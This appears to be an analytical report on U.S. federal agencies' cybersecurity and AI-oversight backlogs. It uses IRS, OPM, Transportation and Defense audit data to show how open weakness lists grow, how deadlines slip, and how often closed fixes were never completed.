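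USDA chose to catch AI when it buys technology. Its chief information officer's office promised to have a checklist by June 30, 2026, that would confirm, for every technology purchase, that staff had entered any AI in the inventory and decided whether it was high-impact. The chief AI officer or a delegate would approve or deny each submission. The checklist should work well for new purchases but won't catch free websites or AI that staff build themselves. The office also plans a process for reviewing authorized systems when someone adds AI to them. It has to submit a copy of the checklist to complete its response on the inventory, but the inspectors didn't ask it to search for uses that earlier surveys had missed.

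### Measuring what a list leaves out

A short list can mean that an agency has few weaknesses or that it has found only a few of its weaknesses. To tell which, auditors can examine the same systems without consulting the agency's list and then compare results. They can divide the number of weaknesses that only they found by the number that either they or the agency found. A high ratio means that the agency is poor at detecting its own weaknesses.

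Suppose auditors examine ten systems at each of two imaginary agencies:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses on the agency's own list | 4 | 45 |
| Weaknesses the auditors found | 18 | 30 |
| Weaknesses on both lists | 2 | 25 |
| All weaknesses found | 20 | 50 |
| Weaknesses only the auditors found | 16 | 5 |
| Ratio | 80% | 10% |
| Estimated total, including those nobody found | 36 | 54 |

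Agency A had missed 80% of the weaknesses that anyone found there, while Agency B had missed 10%. Yet judging by their own lists, Agency A looks more than ten times as secure as Agency B.

The estimated total comes from a method ecologists use to count animals. At Agency A, the auditors found 18 weaknesses, and the agency had already listed two of them, or one in nine. If the agency had listed one in nine of all its weaknesses, the four on its list would imply a total of 36. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both searches tend to find the obvious weaknesses, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

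New York City has an example from AI regulation. Its Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to have the tools audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all of these were violations, the city missed about 94% of the cases, either 16 of 17 or 17 of 18, depending on whether its one case was among the auditors' 17. The true share could be lower, but many of the auditors' cases would have to be mistaken for the city's count to be reasonable.

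The city also relied on complaints, and had received two in the law's first two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 line about hiring tools, about three-quarters never reached the department. Job candidates were also unlikely to know when an employer had broken the law, since the violation might be the employer's failure to tell them about the tool.

The ratio is fair only if both searches cover the same systems over the same period and define a weakness the same way. It also depends on how hard the auditors look. If they only read the agency's paperwork, they will find little that the agency missed, and the ratio will be low whatever the state of the systems. If they pick the systems they expect to be worst, the ratio may overstate the agency's failures elsewhere.

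These counts are seldom available for federal agencies. VA's auditors described types of deficiencies without saying how many VA already knew about. GAO found "several" AI tools missing from the IRS inventory, but it was following up particular suspicions, so even an exact number wouldn't show how many others were missing. USDA's figures come closest, with 73 of 82 known AI uses (89%) missing from its security records. Those figures compare two of the department's own lists, so they leave out any AI use absent from both.

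A rougher version of the ratio needs no new audit. CMS records the source of each weakness in its POAMs, so it can calculate what share of its entries came from outsiders. The share will be misleadingly low at an agency that outsiders rarely examine, and it leaves out findings that nobody recorded. OMB's AI inventory has no field for who noticed a shortfall, so agencies can't use it to calculate even this share.

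## How backlogs grow and deadlines slip

An agency's backlog is every weakness on the list whose record is still open, whether or not it is overdue. It grows whenever staff open records faster than they close them, so an agency can repair hundreds of weaknesses in a year and still end up with a larger backlog.

This year's backlog is last year's, plus the records opened, minus the records closed. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security, gives a small example. In May 2025 GAO had 39 priority recommendations for the department. Over the next 14 months the department carried out five, and GAO dropped two that were no longer valid and added seven. The list still had 39 recommendations, so the totals alone don't show these changes.

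When a backlog holds steady like that, the average time an item stays on it is the number of open items divided by the number added per year, a rule known as Little's law. GAO added about six a year, so a recommendation would stay on Homeland Security's priority list for about six and a half years on average. Fourteen months is too short a period to trust the exact figure, but an outsider can do the calculation from published counts alone.

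### Measuring a backlog

An agency can look better or worse on any of four common measures without changing how well it repairs things.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Closure rate | Records closed in a year, divided by records opened that year |
| Age | Time since somebody found the weakness, averaged over the open records |
| Overdue share | Open records past the due date now on record, divided by all open records |
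| Time to clear | Open records, divided by records closed per year |

Suppose an agency has 200 open records, and every year it opens 100 and closes 100. Its closure rate is 100%, and at that pace it could clear the list in two years if no new records arrived. It then buys a better scanner, and the next year it opens 300 records and closes 150. Its closure rate falls to 50% and its backlog rises to 350, even though it fixed 50% more weaknesses than the year before and now knows about many it used to miss. The average age of its open records would probably fall, because so many of them are new.

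Bundling has the opposite effect. If 60 servers lack the same patch, staff can open 60 records or one. Replacing the 60 records with one cuts the backlog by 59 without patching anything. The single record stays open until staff patch the last server, so the other 59 repairs may never show up as closures.

The share of repairs listed as overdue depends partly on whether an agency can replace their due dates. CMS keeps the original date when a repair slips, but an agency that overwrites it can be years behind with nothing listed as overdue. The share can also rise when an agency makes progress, because quickly closing the easy, on-time records leaves a shorter list with a larger proportion of late ones.

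The average age of a backlog can mislead in a similar way. VA OIG's contractor found that VA had improved at repairing new vulnerabilities on network devices, but that deficiencies like those of earlier years persisted elsewhere. If an agency starts repairing new flaws within weeks, mostly old ones will remain, and the average age of its backlog will rise.

### The IRS and its 12,089 POAMs

The IRS is the best case to quantify because its inspector general counted every POAM. TIGTA's *Security Weaknesses Are Not Timely Resolved and Effectively Managed* (2023) covers the 12,089 POAMs that the IRS created from January 2005 to late August 2022. The IRS had closed 9,534 of them (79%), and 2,555 were still open.

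Over those 17 years and eight months, the IRS opened an average of about 685 records a year and closed about 540, so the backlog grew by about 145 a year. At that rate of closure, the IRS would need about 4.7 years to clear the 2,555 open records, even if nobody found another weakness.

The long average hides a change in pace. TIGTA also gave figures for records created since the start of 2018, leaving out drafts, duplicates and cancelled records:

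| | Created 2005–2022 | Created 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Records created | 12,089 | 4,370 |
| Closed | 9,534 | 3,139 |
| Still open | 2,555 | 1,231 |
| Created per year | 685 | 940 |
| Closed per year | 540 | 675 |

After 2018, the IRS opened records at least a third faster than its long-run average. It may have had more weaknesses or become better at finding them, and the counts fit either explanation. The 675 closures a year are a minimum because they exclude any older records that staff closed in that period.

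The size of the backlog is uncertain. By November 2022, TIGTA put the number of "active" POAMs at about 1,800, compared with 2,555 open in August. The active category includes completed records awaiting review but not drafts, and TIGTA didn't reconcile the two counts. Clearing 1,800 records would take 3.3 years. The 3,139 closed records also include 166 where an official had signed a risk acceptance, so about one in 20 closures involved no promise of a repair.

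More than 500 of the open records were late. The IRS calls a POAM late when it is open past its original due date, even if the deadline was extended, so late is a stricter test than overdue. Of the 1,231 open records created since 2018, 453 (37%) were late. Across the agency, 23 late POAMs had critical or high severity, and the IRS had known about the weaknesses in four of them since 2017.

Counting records also gives a missing patch the same weight as a replacement computer system. The IRS estimated that resolving the weaknesses it recorded from 2018 to August 2022 would cost $905 million. The 3,139 records it closed had estimates totaling $134.5 million, about $43,000 each. If the $905 million covers the same 4,370 records, the 1,231 still open average about $626,000 each, nearly 15 times as much. The IRS had closed 72% of the records, but they accounted for only 15% of the estimated cost.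 At that rate of spending, resolving the rest would take more than 26 years.

The 26-year figure is too unreliable to plan around because the cost estimates behind it are poor. IRS procedures require staff to replace the estimate with the actual cost when they close a record, but they hadn't done so for any of the 3,139 records. None of the eight business units that TIGTA interviewed knew about the requirement. A few very large estimates could account for most of the total. Still, 26 years is longer than 4.7 years, as one would expect if staff close the cheap repairs first, so 4.7 years is probably too short.

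IRS staff have 60 days from finding a weakness to record it. They also missed that deadline, for 1,381 of the 4,370 records (32%), including 90 of critical or high severity. If an agency counted a weakness's age from the day it opened the record, these weaknesses would look newer than they are.

Reviews of the records ran late too. A central IRS team must review each new POAM within 45 days, each late one within 45 days of its becoming late, and each closed one within 60 days. TIGTA chose 401 records and found that the team had missed its time limits for 291 (73%). Of the 282 closed records in the sample, 138 (49%) had late closure reviews. The sample was judgmental, so the percentages can't be projected to the other records, although its mix of statuses was nearly the same as the full set's. The team eventually finished every required review. A late review doesn't prove that a repair was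 late, but it delays the discovery of a late repair or a premature closure.

In 295 of the 401 records (74%), staff had left out required updates or comments on due dates, or hadn't properly justified a changed date. That makes it hard to tell which extensions had good reasons. The IRS agreed to all four of TIGTA's recommendations and, according to MeriTalk, promised to finish the work by May 15, 2024.

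### Other agencies' lists

Few audits give a count as complete as the IRS one, but dividing the number of open POAMs by the number of systems allows a rough comparison. DOT OIG (2013) found more than 6,700 open POAMs at the Department of Transportation, and DOT OIG's *FISMA 2014* (2014) counted 458 systems there a year later, or roughly 15 POAMs per system. According to OPM OIG's fiscal 2025 audit, OPM had 208 open POAMs, although that number should be close to the number of unmet or partly met security controls (required safeguards), and OPM's own tests had found more than 740 of those on 35 systems.

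| Agency | Systems | Open items | Items per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS, 2022 | 142 | 2,555 POAMs | 18 |
| Transportation, 2013–14 | 458 | 6,700 POAMs | 15 |
| OPM, 2025 | 35 | 208 POAMs | 6 |
| OPM, 2025 | 35 | 740 unmet controls | 21 |

If all 208 POAMs belong to those 35 systems, OPM's list has only about a third as many POAMs per system as the other two lists, but OPM has more unmet controls per system than either of those lists has POAMs. Because one POAM can properly cover several related controls, the gap of more than 500 between OPM's unmet controls and its POAMs isn't a count of missing records. But OPM OIG concluded that OPM hadn't consistently opened POAMs for risks it had identified. OPM agreed to fix this, but said it had changed its process in 2025 to track and close "only the significant findings" to save paperwork and staff time. That may be a sensible use of staff, but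 it will shrink the backlog without any repairs, so the 2025 and 2026 counts won't be comparable.

Three OPM systems had flaws in how they encrypt data in transit. OPM had POAMs for the flaws, but the estimated completion dates had passed and nobody had set new ones. One of those POAMs had been open since fiscal 2022. OPM is further behind on logging. In August 2021, OMB gave agencies a year to start keeping basic security logs. Three years after that deadline, 19 of the 55 OPM systems that OPM OIG examined still didn't meet the basic standard. OPM replied that its leaders had approved a phased schedule and that it would finish collecting logs from its remaining systems by the end of fiscal 2026.

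Inspectors general also publish how many audit recommendations are open and how many they closed. VA's auditors closed six of 23 in a year (26%), and the National Archives' closed eight of 28 (29%). The Energy Department's actions led to the closure of 19 of 63 (30%) in fiscal 2024, MeriTalk reported. The rates are similar even though the three agencies are very different. They are also consistent with GAO's letter to Homeland Security, which said agencies across the government had carried out 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier. An agency that closed a quarter of its open recommendations every year would have closed 76% of any batch after five years.

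The match may be partly luck, because three agencies are a small sample and IG recommendations differ from GAO's. If the pace is typical, a tenth of each batch would still be open after eight years. The last recommendations may take longer to close than this pace implies, because those that stay open for years are likely to be the difficult ones.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young rated HHS's security program "Not Effective" for fiscal 2025, the sixth year in a row, according to HHS OIG's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services’ Compliance*. HHS reached level 3 of 5 on the core metrics and level 1 on the supplemental ones. One of the firm's ten recommendations was that HHS make its divisions fix flaws within the department's own deadlines. HHS rejected three of the ten, and all ten are open. The IG expects the next update on them in April 2027.

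By contrast, the Homeland Security inspector general rated the department's program effective for fiscal 2023, at level 4 in all five security functions. Yet the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which is part of the department, had expired POAMs. FEMA told auditors that it had reduced their number and aimed to reduce it further, HSToday reported. Department-wide grades like those from GAO or inspectors general can average out such a problem in one agency.

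### How many GAO recommendations are open

The share of GAO's cybersecurity recommendations left unfinished across the government depends on which ones GAO counts. Of the 4,310 it had made since 2010, 515 (12%) were still open in August 2025. In an April 2026 blog post, GAO (2026) reported that agencies had acted on about 3,300 of about 4,000 recommendations, which leaves about 700, or 18%. Part of the difference may be recommendations that GAO closed without any agency carrying them out, like the two it dropped at Homeland Security, which would count toward the 18% but not the 12%.

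Agencies' record looks much worse on a narrower set of recommendations. SecurityWeek's *Majority of GAO's Cybersecurity Recommendations Not Implemented by Federal Agencies* reported that, by December 2022, agencies hadn't implemented 190 of 335 public recommendations (57%) about a comprehensive cybersecurity strategy. Writing and carrying out a strategy takes many offices and several years, while changing a setting on one system might take an afternoon. GAO says State Department officials acted right away on many of the hundreds of recommendations from a review of the department's security. A few reviews like that could raise the government-wide implementation rate considerably.

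Many of the open recommendations are also not public. GAO (2026) counted 95 for State's chief information officer in January 2026, and 71 of them were too sensitive to publish. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025) lists 34 for Transportation, 14 of them sensitive.

New recommendations keep arriving in large batches. On November 18, 2026, GAO published a report on zero trust, a security design in which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside. GAO's *Information Security* page lists 40 open recommendations from that report, equal to about 8% of the 515 open in August 2025. Agencies could close several of them fairly quickly because they involve only documentation, such as recording how mature the security of their most valuable systems is.

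### Why repairs run late

Auditors repeatedly identify the same causes of delay: no one is responsible for the repair, it has no funding, the deadline was never realistic, the system is too old to change easily, or too few people are available to do the work. The evidence comes mostly from interviews with the officials responsible, who have an obvious reason to blame a lack of money rather than a lack of effort, though some records support their explanations.

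At Transportation in 2013, about 37% of the open POAMs had no planned start date and almost 65% listed no cost, including some that DOT OIG considered high priority. The due dates on such records are guesses, because nobody has worked out when the repair will begin or who will pay for it. Deadlines set by severity can also be unrealistic. CMS allows 15 days to fix a critical flaw whether the repair is a patch or a new system, so staff know from the start that they'll miss some deadlines.

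The IRS recorded costs but made little use of them. OMB wanted POAMs tied to the budget, but IRS officials told TIGTA that they considered the backlog as a whole, not individual POAMs, when asking for operating funds. Managers in the business units said a lack of those funds seriously slowed their repairs. They also couldn't always hire the people they needed to fix the weaknesses their units were responsible for, because a September 2020 memo from the chief information officer reserved technical work for the central IT organization.

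TIGTA gave details for three business units and one large shared computing system:

| Part of the IRS | Active POAMs | Late | Own POAM procedures | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics | 160 | 140 (88%) | None | 1.5 on technical fixes |
| Taxpayer Advocate Service | 10 | 6 (60%) | None | 1, since August 2022 |
| Criminal Investigation | 128 | 73 (57%) | Since 2022 | 2 |
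| General Support System-34 | 135 | 40 (30%) | Since February 2022 | 2 recent hires and 2 part-time contractors |

TIGTA pointed out that the two units without procedures had the highest percentages of late records. But the shared system, which did best, had also hired people with compliance experience, so the figures don't separate the effect of the procedures from that of the staff. The research unit sent in evidence to close 25 POAMs after its first interview with the auditors, so some of its 140 late records may have been repairs that staff had finished but not reported.

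The Taxpayer Advocate Service had one employee for ten records, so its workload can't explain why six were late. It mostly blamed restrictions on the systems. In 2020 the IRS had sorted 395 systems and applications by how much work its developers would do on them. For some, they would make only the changes needed to keep the system running and secure, plus required updates such as those for each filing season. The policy allows security repairs, but they compete for the attention of developers who are told to change as little as possible. Age is also a problem at VA, whose auditors found several outdated operating systems, according to FedScoop's *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees*.

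Ownership can also fail at the top. FedScoop reported that GAO blamed some of VA's software management problems partly on the vacant chief information officer post. Until March 2023, the central team at the IRS had no formal way to take a neglected POAM to more senior managers. It then adopted a three-level escalation process.

That team shrank from 16 full-time employees in 2016 to 12 in 2020 and eight in late 2022, when each was responsible for about 225 active POAMs. Team members said they could do only basic oversight. The cuts came while the IRS was opening records faster than before.

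The IRS has since cut its IT staff by a reported 42%. If closures fell in proportion, the IRS would close about 313 POAMs a year instead of 540. At its long-run rate of new entries, the backlog would grow by about 370 a year instead of 145. Clearing the existing 2,555 records would take more than eight years even with no new entries. Closures might not fall that much, since the IRS could protect its security staff or retire old systems along with their weaknesses. A smaller staff may also find and record fewer weaknesses, so the backlog could look stable while the IRS became less secure.

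### The Pentagon's office for responsible AI

Offices that oversee AI can run short of people in the same way. The Defense Department's chief digital and AI office has a division for "Responsible AI", the department's term for making its AI safe and trustworthy. As of February 2026, the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions for this work, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials reported 378 AI uses across the department that month, or about 126 for each filled position. The military services and defense agencies carry out most of the work, but they depend on the central office for policy and guidance.

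The Defense Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI set out 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. By April 2026, 29 of them were incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post summarizing the GAO report. The department had finished 35 in about four years, and at that pace it would need a little over three more years for the rest. They could take longer if the department did the easy ones first, as with the IRS's POAMs.

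Bot Mutiny adds that the council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that officials in four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during that time that the council could have helped with. The office said it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was being reorganized. In October 2026, GAO recommended that the office define the council's roles and meeting schedule and deal with its staffing needs, and the department agreed with both recommendations. But GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI issues, which were still open in May 2026, a sign that agreement doesn't reliably lead to action.

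### What AI does to the backlog

AI can lengthen a backlog by helping staff find weaknesses, and shorten it by helping them write and test repairs. It can also help attackers. Public audits don't separate weaknesses found with AI from others, or compare repair times with and without AI tools, so AI's effect on federal backlogs in 2026 is unmeasured.

At its long-run rates, the IRS would need to close 27% more records just to stop its backlog from growing. If AI tools raised new entries by 20% and left closures unchanged, the backlog would grow by about 282 records a year, nearly twice the long-run rate. If the tools raised both entries and closures by 20%, the backlog would grow by about 174 records a year, still faster than the long-run rate, because the IRS opens more records than it closes.

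Finding flaws will probably speed up before repairing them does. A scan can run overnight without anyone's permission to change the system. A repair has to be tested on a copy, installed and checked with another scan, and on an old system it may also need a director's approval. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, found that defenders have trouble using AI security tools because the tools are hard to test and there is not enough data and guidance on using them. An agency that can't test a tool has good reason not to let it change a payment system unsupervised.

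Meanwhile, old weaknesses have become more dangerous. GAO describes an attack in February 2026 in which an unskilled attacker used several commercial AI services to break into devices. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents, and the devices had weak passwords and no second login step. An agency might well have already had a POAM for each of these weaknesses. When AI lets unskilled attackers try old weaknesses on a large scale, each month a weakness stays in the backlog carries more risk, even if the backlog doesn't grow.

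### A hypothetical AI backlog

The same arithmetic works for AI shortfalls. A department with 90 high-impact AI uses, each of which must meet the seven minimum practices, would have 630 items to check. If it failed 20% of them, it would have 126 shortfalls. That rate is invented, but it isn't extreme, given how many impact assessments and independent evaluations agencies still hadn't finished in December 2024. If staff could repair four shortfalls a month, they would need about two years and seven months, assuming no new ones appeared.

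M-25-21 applies the consequences to each use, so the department also needs to know how many uses have at least one failure. If the same uses fail every practice, 18 uses are noncompliant and 72 are compliant. If failures occur randomly and independently, the chance that a use meets all seven practices is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. About 19 of the 90 uses would then comply, and the department would have to switch off the other 71 or find a lawful exception for each.

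If failures are random, the order of repairs matters a lot. The table assumes that staff start with the uses that lack only one practice. Rounding brings the total to 125 shortfalls.

| Practices missing | Uses | Shortfalls | Months until all are repaired | Compliant uses by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 8 | 52 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 21 | 77 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 28 | 87 |
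| 4 | 3 | 12 | 31 | 90 |

After about eight months, 52 uses would comply. If staff had started with the worst uses instead, 33 repairs would have brought only ten more uses into compliance, for a total of 29. Either way, 92 shortfalls would remain. Starting with the nearly compliant uses gets the most services running lawfully, but it leaves the uses with the most missing safeguards until last, and those may be the most likely to hurt somebody. The department could switch those off until they are fixed.

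The results depend heavily on the 20% figure. At 10%, the department would have 63 shortfalls and 43 compliant uses, and repairs would take 16 months. At 30%, it would have 189 shortfalls and seven compliant uses, and repairs would take almost four years.

New shortfalls would also keep appearing. If the department added 30 high-impact uses a year with the same failure rate, it would have 42 more shortfalls. If 5% of the 504 items that passed also lapsed each year, perhaps because a vendor updates a model and the old test results no longer apply, or a trained operator leaves, that would add another 25. The total would be 67 new shortfalls a year against 48 repairs. After a year the backlog would be 145, larger than when the work began. The department would need to make about six repairs a month to keep the backlog steady and 16 a month to clear it within the year.

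The steady rate of four repairs a month is the least realistic part of the example, because some practices take much more work than others. Training the operators of one system might take a week. Setting up appeals for people harmed by AI-assisted decisions could require lawyers, new software and caseworkers. If staff did the training first, the department would report fast progress for several months before its repairs slowed.

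## How often a closed item has really been fixed

An agency can also shrink its backlog by closing records before staff have finished the repairs. A premature closure looks like a legitimate one from outside, because the record gets a completion date and drops out of the count of open items. Somebody has to check the system itself to tell them apart.

TIGTA, the IRS's inspector general, has repeatedly checked whether closed security fixes were complete. *Improved Controls Are Needed to Ensure That All Planned Corrective Actions* (2013) found that 8 of 19 (42%) were incomplete. *Some Corrective Actions to Address Reported Information Technology Weaknesses* (2024) found that 1 of 20 (5%) was. The IRS probably improved, but by less than the difference between those percentages.

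### How the IRS closes a fix

All of these fixes were planned corrective actions (PCAs) that answered TIGTA's own recommendations. The current closing procedure is in the IRS's *1.29.1 Authorities and Responsibilities* (2024), a chapter of the agency's staff manual:

1. Claim: the managers responsible for the repair describe on a standard form what they did, and ask to close the item.
2. Evidence: they supply supporting documents, and their unit's audit coordinator checks the form and updates a Treasury database that tracks audit recommendations.
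3. Sign-off: the executive responsible for the repair signs the form to certify the work.
4. Change of status: Enterprise Audit Management, a central office under the chief risk officer, reviews the documents and approves the closure.
5. Later check: the central office reviews the documents again for a sample of closed items. TIGTA can see closures in the database and may test some of them itself.

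The central office can do its part without looking at the repaired system, so it depends on the managers' account and the executive's signature. In 2013 TIGTA found that neither was reliable. The forms typically repeated the IRS's original promise in the past tense. Executives who weren't responsible for the repair had signed 30 of the 60 forms that TIGTA could examine. On 11 of those 30, the coordinator had also signed as the approving official. One manager explained that signers vouched only for the wording on the form.

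The documentation was also poor. The only copy of the documents for one closure had been on a computer that crashed. The office responsible for auditing closed items hadn't audited any of the eight incomplete ones, and its staff told TIGTA they lacked the expertise.

### Five audits of closed fixes

TIGTA returned to the subject in 2018 with two audits. *Controls Continue to Need Improvement to Ensure That All Planned Corrective Actions* covered security fixes, and *Improved Controls Are Needed to Ensure That Corrective Actions* covered other IT fixes. TIGTA's *Some Corrective Actions to Address Reported Information Technology Weaknesses* (2020) and the 2024 audit drew on all the items the IT organization had closed, whether or not they involved security.

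In each audit, the auditors picked a judgmental sample, and in at least three they chose higher-risk fixes. They read the documents, asked for more when those weren't enough, and tested what they could. In 2013 they also visited IRS sites and logged in to the systems.

| Audit | Closed fixes covered | Fixes tested | Incomplete | Closures with adequate documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, security | 147, closed 2008–2012 | 19 | 8 (42%) | 24 of 69 |
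| 2018, security | 63, closed up to March 2018 | 23 | 10 (43%) | 12 of 63 |
| 2018, other IT | 203, closed 2012–2016 | 20 | 4 (20%) | 10 of 16 |
| 2020, all IT | 74, closed in fiscal 2017–2018 | 15 | 4 (27%) | 6 of 14 |
| 2024, all IT | 270, closed in fiscal 2019–2022 | 20 | 1 (5%) | 18 of 20 |

Of the 97 fixes, 27 were incomplete. The IRS had done none of the promised work on two of them and some of it on the other 25.

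### What the IRS had left undone

The 27 failures vary widely in seriousness. The mildest came from the 2020 audit. The IRS had promised to stop its help desk software from recording tickets as resolved before anyone had reported them. TIGTA searched 281,102 tickets closed in fiscal 2018, found three with impossible times, and counted the fix as incomplete. A contractor corrected the software within weeks.

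Another failure in the same audit was much worse. The IRS had promised to install security patches on time on its file transfer servers, some of which sit in a buffer zone between the internet and the IRS's own network. As evidence, it provided its patching procedures and a set of patch reports. But the reports showed that seven critical patches had missed the 30-day limit, taking 216 days on average. Twenty of 199 patches in the next category had missed a 90-day limit, taking 157 days on average. Managers said staff had to scan and patch the servers in the buffer zone by hand.

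The IRS had also promised to prove that it could restore essential systems quickly enough after a disaster, and it had identified 39 systems that needed such proof. TIGTA found that the IRS had closed the item when only nine of them had passed a recovery test. One had failed, and the IRS had no results for the other 29.

Some fixes were complete at first but didn't last. In 2012 the IRS installed a tool to inventory its hardware and software, as it had promised. It retired the tool in November 2015 because it didn't meet a new Homeland Security requirement, and the two replacements couldn't build a complete inventory. By the 2018 security audit, the IRS had been without the capability for more than two and a half years. The managers who closed the item may have done so honestly, but the weakness had returned and the list didn't show it.

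In another case, TIGTA found that the IRS had closed an item as completed after deciding not to make the fix. The IRS had agreed to report tax preparers who emailed taxpayers' personal information without encryption, then concluded that the offices that would receive the reports had no authority over careless preparers. That may have been a good reason to drop the fix, but the IRS's own rules required it to ask TIGTA to cancel the promise. The IRS did follow its cancellation process for other fixes. In 2020 TIGTA reviewed all nine that the IRS had formally canceled over two years and found that the right people had approved every one.

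An agency can also close a PCA by moving the unfinished work into POAMs. In 2007 TIGTA recommended that the IRS repair weaknesses it had found in several databases. The IRS promised to put them in a POAM and fix the riskiest first, then closed the PCA as implemented. Four years later TIGTA couldn't determine whether the IRS had tracked or fixed all the weaknesses, and it repeated its recommendation.

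Finally, an agency can do everything it promised and still have the problem. TIGTA had found that the IRS was running old versions of software without deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The IRS promised to define a process for assessing and documenting that risk, and did so with a website and a twice-yearly report. In March 2024 the report listed 939 pieces of software that were nearing or past the end of their supported life, or that the IRS hadn't authorized. The IRS could produce a risk decision for only three of them. TIGTA rated this fix as fully implemented but not effective, so it isn't the one incomplete fix in the table's 2024 row.

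### Checking the papers and checking the repair

After the 2013 audit, the IRS set up the checks that TIGTA had asked for. On October 1, 2014, an internal controls office began monthly reviews of a statistical sample that gave every closed item an equal chance of selection. A year later a single office, Audit Coordination, took over tracking closures. It added quarterly reviews and held four rounds of training for the coordinators in each unit between December 2016 and February 2018.

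The files improved. TIGTA sorted the 63 security fixes in its 2018 audit by closing date:

| Closed | Fixes | Adequate documents in the database | Adequate documents anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 to April 2013 | 14 | 0 | 9 (64%) |
| April 2013 to September 2015 | 29 | 4 (14%) | 21 (72%) |
| October 2015 to March 2018 | 20 | 8 (40%) | 16 (80%) |

The last column adds the documents that the IRS found elsewhere after TIGTA asked for them, which took up to two months because some of the people who knew where to look had left or changed jobs. Counting documents held anywhere, as TIGTA did in 2013, the share of closures with adequate documents rose from 35% (24 of 69) in 2013 to 73% in 2018. The lower 2018 figure, 12 of 63, covers only documents in the database, so it isn't comparable with the 2013 figure. Staff had apparently learned to keep evidence but were not yet filing it consistently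 in the database.

Yet 10 of the 23 security fixes that TIGTA tested in 2018 were still incomplete. TIGTA blamed the review process. Reviewers checked that the right executive had signed the form and that the uploaded documents supported the closure, but they didn't check whether anyone had made the repair, and they again said they lacked the expertise to judge one. The IRS had updated its manual to define adequate documentation, but it hadn't told reviewers to evaluate whether a fix was complete.

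If the reviewers had received the file on the unpatched server in the claims-payment system, it might have contained a new patching procedure, a corrected inventory and a signature from the right executive. They could have passed all of it while the server still lacked its patch.

The IRS agreed to have one group of reviewers assess whether closed fixes were complete and seemed to work, while another kept checking documents. It warned that it couldn't review a majority of its closed recommendations. In January 2020, it sent the staff who approve closures to a class on evidence. It also began requiring the manager in charge of a fix to sign the form along with the executive.

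The old habit persisted in places. In November 2020 the IRS closed a commitment to repair certain security flaws on time, citing an operating procedure and a desk guide as evidence. When TIGTA examined scans from 2023, 14 of 23 items, whose details it redacted, were past the 60-day limit. Managers in the central office explained that they had considered how the documents would help staff repair the flaws, not whether staff had repaired them. This was the one incomplete fix of 2024, and it fits the 2018 diagnosis.

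### How much the IRS improved

The fall from 42% to 5% overstates the improvement, partly because the first and last audits covered different kinds of work. In 2013 TIGTA tested only security fixes, while in 2024 it tested a mix that included rules for approving purchases. Security fixes at the same agency were incomplete more often than other IT fixes in 2018 (43% versus 20%). The two 2018 samples combined are a fairer starting point, with 14 of 43 fixes (33%) incomplete. The rate then fell to 27% in 2020 and 5% in 2024.

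Chance is a weaker objection, though the samples are small. If they had been random, the 2024 result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 25%, and the 2020 result with a rate between 8% and 55%. Luck alone would produce a gap as wide as the one between 2020 and 2024 about 9% of the time, and a gap as wide as the one between the combined 2018 samples and 2024 between 1% and 2% of the time. But TIGTA's auditors chose the fixes by judgment, so these calculations show only how little can be learned from a sample of 15 or 20. The rates also can't be projected to all closed fixes, which were probably less risky than the ones the auditors chose.

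TIGTA's counting method also favors the later audits, because TIGTA counted a fix as implemented if it was complete when the auditors looked, even if the IRS had closed it too early. The IRS had promised to study ways to encrypt the taxpayer data it shares with private debt collectors and then choose one. It closed that item in 2019 after doing the study, but didn't choose a method until February 2023. In 2020, two of the 11 "implemented" fixes were also unfinished when the IRS closed them.

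Adding the early closures and the fix that didn't work to the incomplete ones gives a stricter measure:

| | 2020 audit | 2024 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete when tested | 4 | 1 |
| Closed early, finished later | 2 | 1 |
| Complete but ineffective | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 of 15 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| TIGTA confirmed that the fix worked | 7 of 15 (47%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The stricter measure still improves, but to 15% rather than 5%. It can't be extended further back because the two 2018 audits didn't test whether fixes worked.

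TIGTA couldn't test whether the remaining fixes worked. For one of them, the IRS had promised to install a tool that would find sensitive data on its internal file-sharing sites, and it closed the item in October 2016. TIGTA reported in 2018 that the tool missed some of the data, and the IRS reopened the item. The IRS closed it again in October 2019 with a new tool, but was still testing that tool during TIGTA's 2024 audit, so nobody knew whether the second fix worked any better than the first.

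An agency can also raise its completion rate by promising less. The IRS kept its promise to define a process for old software, but it would have broken a promise to assess the risk of every old version. In 2020, TIGTA couldn't test four fixes because the IRS had promised only steps such as a feasibility analysis. Nobody has measured whether IRS promises became vaguer over the decade.

The improvement is also hard to credit to any one reform. Monthly reviews and central ownership weren't enough by themselves, since both were in place before the closures in the 2020 audit, and 40% of those closures fell short on the stricter measure. The bigger improvement came among fixes closed after September 2018, by which time TIGTA had explained that checking paperwork wasn't sufficient and the IRS had agreed to do more. But in the same years the IRS also added the evidence training and the second signature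 and moved the central office, and TIGTA had no similar agency without these changes to compare the IRS with.

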